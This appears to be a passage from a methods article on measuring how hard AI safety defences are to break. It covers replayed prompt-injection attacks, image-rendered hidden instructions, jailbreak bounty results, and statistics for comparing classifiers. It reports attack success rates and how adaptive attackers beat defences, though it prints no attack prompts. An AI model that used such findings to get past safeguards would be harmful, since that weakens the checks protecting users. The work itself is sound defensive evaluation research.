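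Replay can still show whether defences have different weaknesses. Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session to Gandalf's three middle levels. Only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three, and each level caught some that the other two missed. This is good evidence that combining the defences would stop more attacks, whichever of them is strongest.

### Replay in the visual-rendering study

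*Render Before Reading* reports how much replay can miss when attackers can't adapt. One automated attacker learned short additions that made hidden instructions more effective. Its attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 92.9% of the time as text, but 14.3% of the time when the researchers turned them into images, which makes the defence look excellent. When the attacker practised on images from the start, it succeeded 56.1% of the time.

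Practising on the real target isn't always better, though. Against GPT-5.4 mini, a different automated attacker succeeded on 21.3% of tasks with attacks carried over from text, but on only 4.0% with attacks it developed on images. The researchers sensibly pooled both kinds of attack.

Their human study used the same approach. The seven experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, as text or as an image. The researchers then replayed all 386 in both forms on 42 combinations of a banking task and an attacker's goal, and counted a combination as broken if any strategy worked. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

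| Model | Combinations broken, text | Combinations broken, image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 of 42 | 3 of 42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 of 42 | 9 of 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 42 | 5 of 42 |

The difference is large for the first two models, but for the other two it consists of a single combination. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that images protected those two models against these experts.

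The experts chose the task, goal and form from a menu, and the paper describes no random assignment. If they worked mostly on text, most of the strategies will have suited text, and images will look safer than they are. The results from the automated attackers show that this effect can be large.

The models also can't be fairly compared with each other. In the trials the paper describes, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its usual instructions, often because it put off financial actions when details were missing. To get results they could measure, the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification, so Haiku's 41 broken combinations reflect a setting that made it easier to attack. The comparison between text and images for Haiku is unaffected, since both used the same instructions.

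A randomised version would not have needed more experts. Each expert could have alternated daily between text and images, with a computer choosing which format each started with and assigning the tasks and goals. The researchers could then have compared the time per break for text and images, and replayed the attacks found on each format separately.

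## Estimating the difference and how much data it takes

Once the labellers have finished, the researcher knows how many confirmed breaks each defence had and how many hours red-teamers spent on it. Dividing the hours by the breaks gives the time per break. It is harder to work out how far the comparison could be wrong and how many hours would make it reliable.

### Comparing two rates

If red-teamers break a defence $e$ times in $T$ hours, they break it at a rate of $e/T$ an hour, which is one over the time per break. To compare two defences, the researcher divides one rate by the other:

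$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{e_1/T_1}{e_2/T_2}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the second defence takes twice as long per break. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, advises researchers to analyse the logarithm of this ratio, which puts a doubling and a halving equally far from zero. The logarithm has a standard error of approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{e_1}+\frac{1}{e_2}}$$

This formula does not include hours, so two breaks give an equally precise estimate of the ratio whether red-teamers took two hours or a thousand to find them.

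Redwood's roughly 1,330 breaks probably included about 450 of the baseline and 225 of the final classifier, given equal hours on all four classifiers. The standard error of the log ratio is then 0.08, and the 95% interval for the twofold difference runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system and two in the exchange classifier. The rate per query was 2.1 times as high for the older system, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 9.4. The interval is wide because red-teamers found only 15 vulnerabilities, even though they sent the two systems 921,000 queries.

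The formula assumes that breaks of each defence occur independently at a constant rate. This means that the chance of a break in the next minute is the same for every red-teamer at all times, whether or not they have just succeeded. Editing a story takes at least a few minutes, so Redwood's breaks may have been more evenly spaced than the formula assumes, which would make its standard error too large. But red-teamers differ in skill, and one who finds a good trick may use it repeatedly, which makes the standard error too small. This is usually the bigger problem.

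### How many hours a comparison needs

Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The logarithm of the true ratio then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away from zero. If both defences get $T$ hours and take $t_1$ and $t_2$ hours per break, the expected numbers of breaks are $T/t_1$ and $T/t_2$. Putting these into the standard error and solving for $T$ gives

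$$T = \frac{2.80^2\,(t_1+t_2)}{\left(\ln (t_2/t_1)\right)^2}$$

Detecting an increase from 13 to 26 minutes per break takes about 10.6 hours of attack on each classifier, which would produce 49 breaks of the weaker one and 25 of the stronger. A similar formula based on the difference between the rates gives 10.2 hours. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* used the second formula to plan its trial.

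Detecting an increase from 40 to 80 hours takes the same 49 and 25 breaks, but each defence now needs about 1,960 hours. For a given ratio, the hours required rise in proportion to the time per break:

| Increase in time per break | Breaks needed, weaker and stronger | Hours per defence if the weaker takes 13 minutes | Hours per defence if the weaker takes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 355 and 284 | 77 | 14,200 |
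| 1.5 times | 119 and 80 | 26 | 4,770 |
| 2 times | 49 and 25 | 10.6 | 1,960 |
| 3 times | 26 and 9 | 5.6 | 1,040 |

The seven experts in the text-to-image study cost about $20,000 for 144 hours. At that rate, detecting a doubling would cost about $3,000 for the two weak classifiers and $540,000 for the two stronger defences.

The best current systems may need far more testing than this. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If that were the true rate, showing that a new version was twice as strong would take about 85,000 hours on each version, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The true rate is very uncertain, because a single break is compatible with anything from about 310 to 69,000 hours per break. Even at 310 hours per break, each version would need about 15,000 hours of testing.

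Dividing the hours unequally between the classifiers hardly helps. To detect a doubling, the most efficient split gives the stronger defence about 40% more time than the weaker one, which reduces the total hours by only 3%. Counting lesser failures, such as attacks that get an answer to one forbidden question instead of six, would reduce the hours much more. However, a new classifier might stop many of those attacks without being any better against the most serious ones.

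### Red-teamers who never succeed

Stronger defences also leave more red-teamers without any success. Suppose ten red-teamers each have up to eight hours to break a defence, and stop after their first success. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 6 hours. Two leave after 3 hours because of other commitments, and five work all eight hours without success.

Statisticians call the last seven people censored. Each would have needed longer than they worked, but nobody knows how much longer. Different ways of handling them give very different results:

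| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time of the three who succeeded | 4.3 hours |
| Total time divided by breaks | 19.7 hours |
| Share who never succeeded | 70% |
| Share expected to be still unsuccessful after eight hours | 64% |

The average of 4.3 hours is misleading because it leaves out 46 of the 59 hours worked. Cochrane warns that excluding censored people almost certainly introduces bias.

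Anthropic's average discovery times have this weakness, and its minimum times have another because they depend on the number of discoveries. The production system had the longest minimum time, 30 hours, but it had only one discovery. The last-generation system had 13, and the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one even if the systems are equally strong.

Dividing the total time by the number of breaks uses everyone's hours, but it describes the defence well only if the rate of breaks is fairly steady. The share of people who never succeed, which Pfister and colleagues call the attacker failure rate, doesn't assume a steady rate, but it depends on how long people try. A player who leaves Gandalf after two prompts counts as a failure just like one who sends two hundred without succeeding, so a dull level could seem more secure than an engaging one.

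The 64% comes from a survival curve, which shows the share of red-teamers who have not yet succeeded at each point in time. Whenever somebody succeeds, the researcher multiplies the current share by the proportion of people still working who did not succeed at that moment. If $d_k$ people out of $n_k$ succeed at time $t_k$, the share remaining at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_k \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

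After the success at 2 hours, nine tenths of the red-teamers have yet to succeed. Two people then leave, so seven are still working when the next success comes at 5 hours, and six when another comes at 6 hours. The estimated share without a success falls to $\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{5}{6}$, or 64%. The two who left count for the time they worked.

This works only if the red-teamers who leave are as likely to break the defence, had they continued, as those who stay. If they leave because they are stuck, the curve will make the defence look weaker than it is.

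Researchers often compare two survival curves with a hazard ratio, which is the ratio of the two groups' success rates at a given moment among people who haven't yet succeeded. A single hazard ratio is a good summary only if the ratio stays roughly constant over time. It wouldn't be if nobody broke one defence for six hours and then everybody quickly did, while one or two people broke the other every hour.

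Time per break suits a test like Redwood's, where each person makes many breaks. Survival curves are better for universal jailbreaks, where each person will probably find at most one. Comparing the share of people who never succeed is fair only if everyone works for about the same time on every defence.

### When nobody breaks the defence

A defence with no breaks doesn't have a failure rate of zero. If breaks occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when

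$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

so $3/T$ is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. Anthropic's red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in their 1,736 hours on the production system. The upper bound is therefore one per 580 hours, which one person working full time would reach in about 15 weeks.

The bound applies only to people with skills and tools similar to those of the bounty programme's participants, and the outside experts who beat Anthropic's two-stage system had different ones. Like any figure based on total hours, the bound would also be far too optimistic if an attack took longer to develop than any one participant had spent.

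The researcher can calculate a second bound from the number of people. If none of 20 red-teamers succeeds, up to about 14% of similar people might still be able to succeed in the same time. This is not very reassuring for a developer worried about one exceptional attacker.

The standard error of a rate ratio also can't be calculated when a defence has zero breaks, because the formula divides by the number of breaks. Cochrane's guidance allows adding 0.5 to each count. If two defences each receive 100 hours, and red-teamers break one four times and the other never, the corrected ratio is 9, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 170. An exact calculation is clearer. If the defences were equally strong, all four breaks would fall on the same defence one time in eight. That chance first drops below 5% at six breaks to none.

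### Breaks by the same person

All these calculations treat breaks as independent. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes many contractors finding simple tactics and applying them repeatedly. Twenty breaks that rely on one tactic are much weaker evidence about a classifier than twenty breaks by people who each found their own tactic. Breaks by the same red-teamer on the same day also share that person's mood, tiredness and luck.

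Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble one another. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, review the standard remedies. The simplest is to multiply the sample size by the design effect,

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups.

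Suppose a contractor completes 25 rewrites in a day, and differences between contractor-days account for 10% of the variance in how long a rewrite takes ($\rho = 0.1$). The design effect is 3.4, so the researcher needs 340 rewrites for the precision of 100 independent ones. One contractor-day cannot give more precision than $1/\rho$, or ten, independent rewrites, however many the contractor completes.

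A small correlation matters a lot when each person contributes many observations. With roughly 180 ratings per person, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3, a $\rho$ of 0.04 would give a design effect of about 8. *IH-Challenge* had only about two tasks per worker for each defence, so the same $\rho$ would hardly matter there.

Rutterford and colleagues note that $\rho$ cannot be calculated for rates, and give a formula that instead uses $k$, the standard deviation between groups divided by the average. In a parallel design where each red-teamer works for $y$ hours, the number of people needed for each defence is

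$$c = 1+\frac{2.80^2\left[(r_1+r_2)/y+k^2(r_1^2+r_2^2)\right]}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rates. If the standard deviation between red-teamers is half the average rate, detecting an increase from 13 to 26 minutes takes 13 people per classifier, each working eight hours. That is 104 hours per classifier, compared with 10.6 if red-teamers did not differ. Even if each person worked 80 hours, the test would still need 11 people per classifier.

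A crossover design avoids much of this need for extra data by cancelling out differences in red-teamers' general skill, but it does not cancel out bad days or the effect of someone being unusually good at breaking one particular defence.

These invented results show how much difference this can make. Six red-teamers each spend one eight-hour day on A and one on B, and toss a coin to decide the order.

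| Red-teamer | Breaks of A | Breaks of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 62 | 35 |

Classifier A takes 46 minutes per break and classifier B takes 82, a ratio of 1.8. If all 97 breaks were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would be 1.2 to 2.7, and B would be clearly stronger.

A bootstrap that resamples whole red-teamers gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws six people at random from the six, allowing repeats, and keeps all the breaks and hours of everyone drawn. They recalculate the ratio, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. About a third of the draws leave out red-teamer 1, giving a ratio of about 3. About a fifth include red-teamer 1 twice, giving a ratio of about 1.2, and when red-teamer 1 is drawn three times the ratio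 is usually below 1. The interval is roughly 0.8 to 3.1, so the test has not established which defence is stronger.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, since six people can't represent all the attackers who might have taken part. Resampling individual breaks would be much worse, because it would treat red-teamer 1's 16 breaks of B as if 16 different people had made them.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports bootstrapped intervals for time per break but does not specify what Redwood resampled. (For the failure rate on ordinary stories, Redwood resampled prompts.) The widths suggest that it resampled individual rewrites. With 450 independent breaks, the baseline's interval would be about 12 to 14 minutes, and with 225, the final classifier's would be about 23 to 30. The published intervals are 12 to 14 and 24 to 29. Redwood could show how much wider the intervals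 should be by publishing the hours and breaks for each contractor on each day.

### Mixed models and randomisation tests

A mixed model estimates the difference between defences while allowing for differences between people and days. For red-teamer $i$ working on defence $d$ on day $j$, one version is

$$\log(\text{expected breaks}) = \log(\text{hours}) + \beta_d + \gamma_j + u_i + v_{id} + w_{ij}$$

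Here $\beta_d$ is the effect of the defence, and $\gamma_j$ covers practice and anything else that changes for everyone from day to day. The other three terms vary at random: $u_i$ is the person's general skill, $v_{id}$ is their particular aptitude for breaking this defence, and $w_{ij}$ is how good a day they are having. The estimated rate ratio between defences 1 and 2 is $e^{\beta_1-\beta_2}$.

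This model suits a study with dozens of red-teamers who work unequal hours and sometimes miss days. It can combine direct and indirect comparisons when each person attacks only some of the defences. But it has to estimate how much people vary, and six people provide little information about that. Separating $v_{id}$ from $w_{ij}$ also requires people to spend more than one day on the same defence. Rutterford and colleagues caution that mixed models need enough groups to work well. They report that a simple t-test on one summary figure per group performs well with few groups.

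A randomisation test needs fewer assumptions. If A and B were identical, each red-teamer's results on each day would have been the same whichever defence the coin had put first. So the researcher can keep each day's results fixed, swap the labels A and B in every way the coins could have fallen, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed 27 breaks. Six coins can fall in 64 ways, and 14 of them give a difference that large, so the P value is 14/64, or 0.22. Treating the breaks as independent would have given about 0.007.

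The reshuffling has to match the assignment. If the researcher had required exactly three people to start with A, only 20 schedules would have been possible, and a two-sided test could not have given a P value below 0.10. For Redwood's experiment, the test would draw a new random order of the four classifiers for each contractor and keep each day's hours and breaks together. Shuffling individual rewrites among the classifiers would be wrong, because Redwood did not assign classifiers one rewrite at a time.

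A randomisation test is better than a mixed model for checking whether a small experiment has found any difference. It remains valid if people improve with practice or repeat the same trick all day. However, it doesn't directly estimate the size of the difference, and it isn't valid for a study without random assignment, such as Anthropic's successive campaigns. A mixed model can adjust for differences between people in such a study, but only those that were recorded.

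With enough data, the choice of method may matter little. Rutterford and colleagues cite a comparison of six methods for yes-or-no outcomes, including a mixed model and a reshuffling test, which found negligible differences in their ability to detect an effect. Ignoring the grouping is a much more serious mistake than choosing a less suitable method that accounts for it.

### When a few people make most of the breaks

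In the invented example, five of the six red-teamers found A easier to break, but red-teamer 1 broke B more than three times as often as A and made 16 of the 35 breaks of B. On average B is stronger, with 82 minutes per break compared with 46 for A. Judged by the most successful attacker on each defence, B is slightly weaker, with 30 minutes per break compared with 34 for A.

Which ranking matters depends on the threat. A company trying to reduce everyday misuse by ordinary users should probably choose B. But B's average isn't very reassuring if the company is worried about a few capable people who could do enormous damage, because somebody has already found a way to break B every half hour.

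A few people had an outsized influence in Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 competition, which is some evidence that skill is concentrated in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from 2026, reports how many vulnerabilities each system had but not how many people found them. The 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system could have been found by 13 people or by three, and the uncertainty would be much greater if it was three.

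The sample may also miss the strongest attackers. One of Redwood's own researchers produced a much more serious failure than the contractors' typical ones. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes how much the failures found depend on who is looking as a serious limitation.

One drawback of reporting only the best red-teamer's result for each defence is that this result is partly luck. If ten equally skilled people each average four breaks a day, the highest daily count will typically be about seven. The highest count also tends to rise with the number of people, so a defence that faced 50 red-teamers will usually look worse than an equally strong one that faced ten.

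It is better to identify the experts before the comparison starts, using a practice task or their past results, and to randomise them separately so that every defence faces the same number. The researcher can then report the time per break separately for experts and for everyone else. The estimate for experts will be imprecise if there are only three or four, so a developer who mainly fears expert attackers should spend most of the budget on recruiting more.
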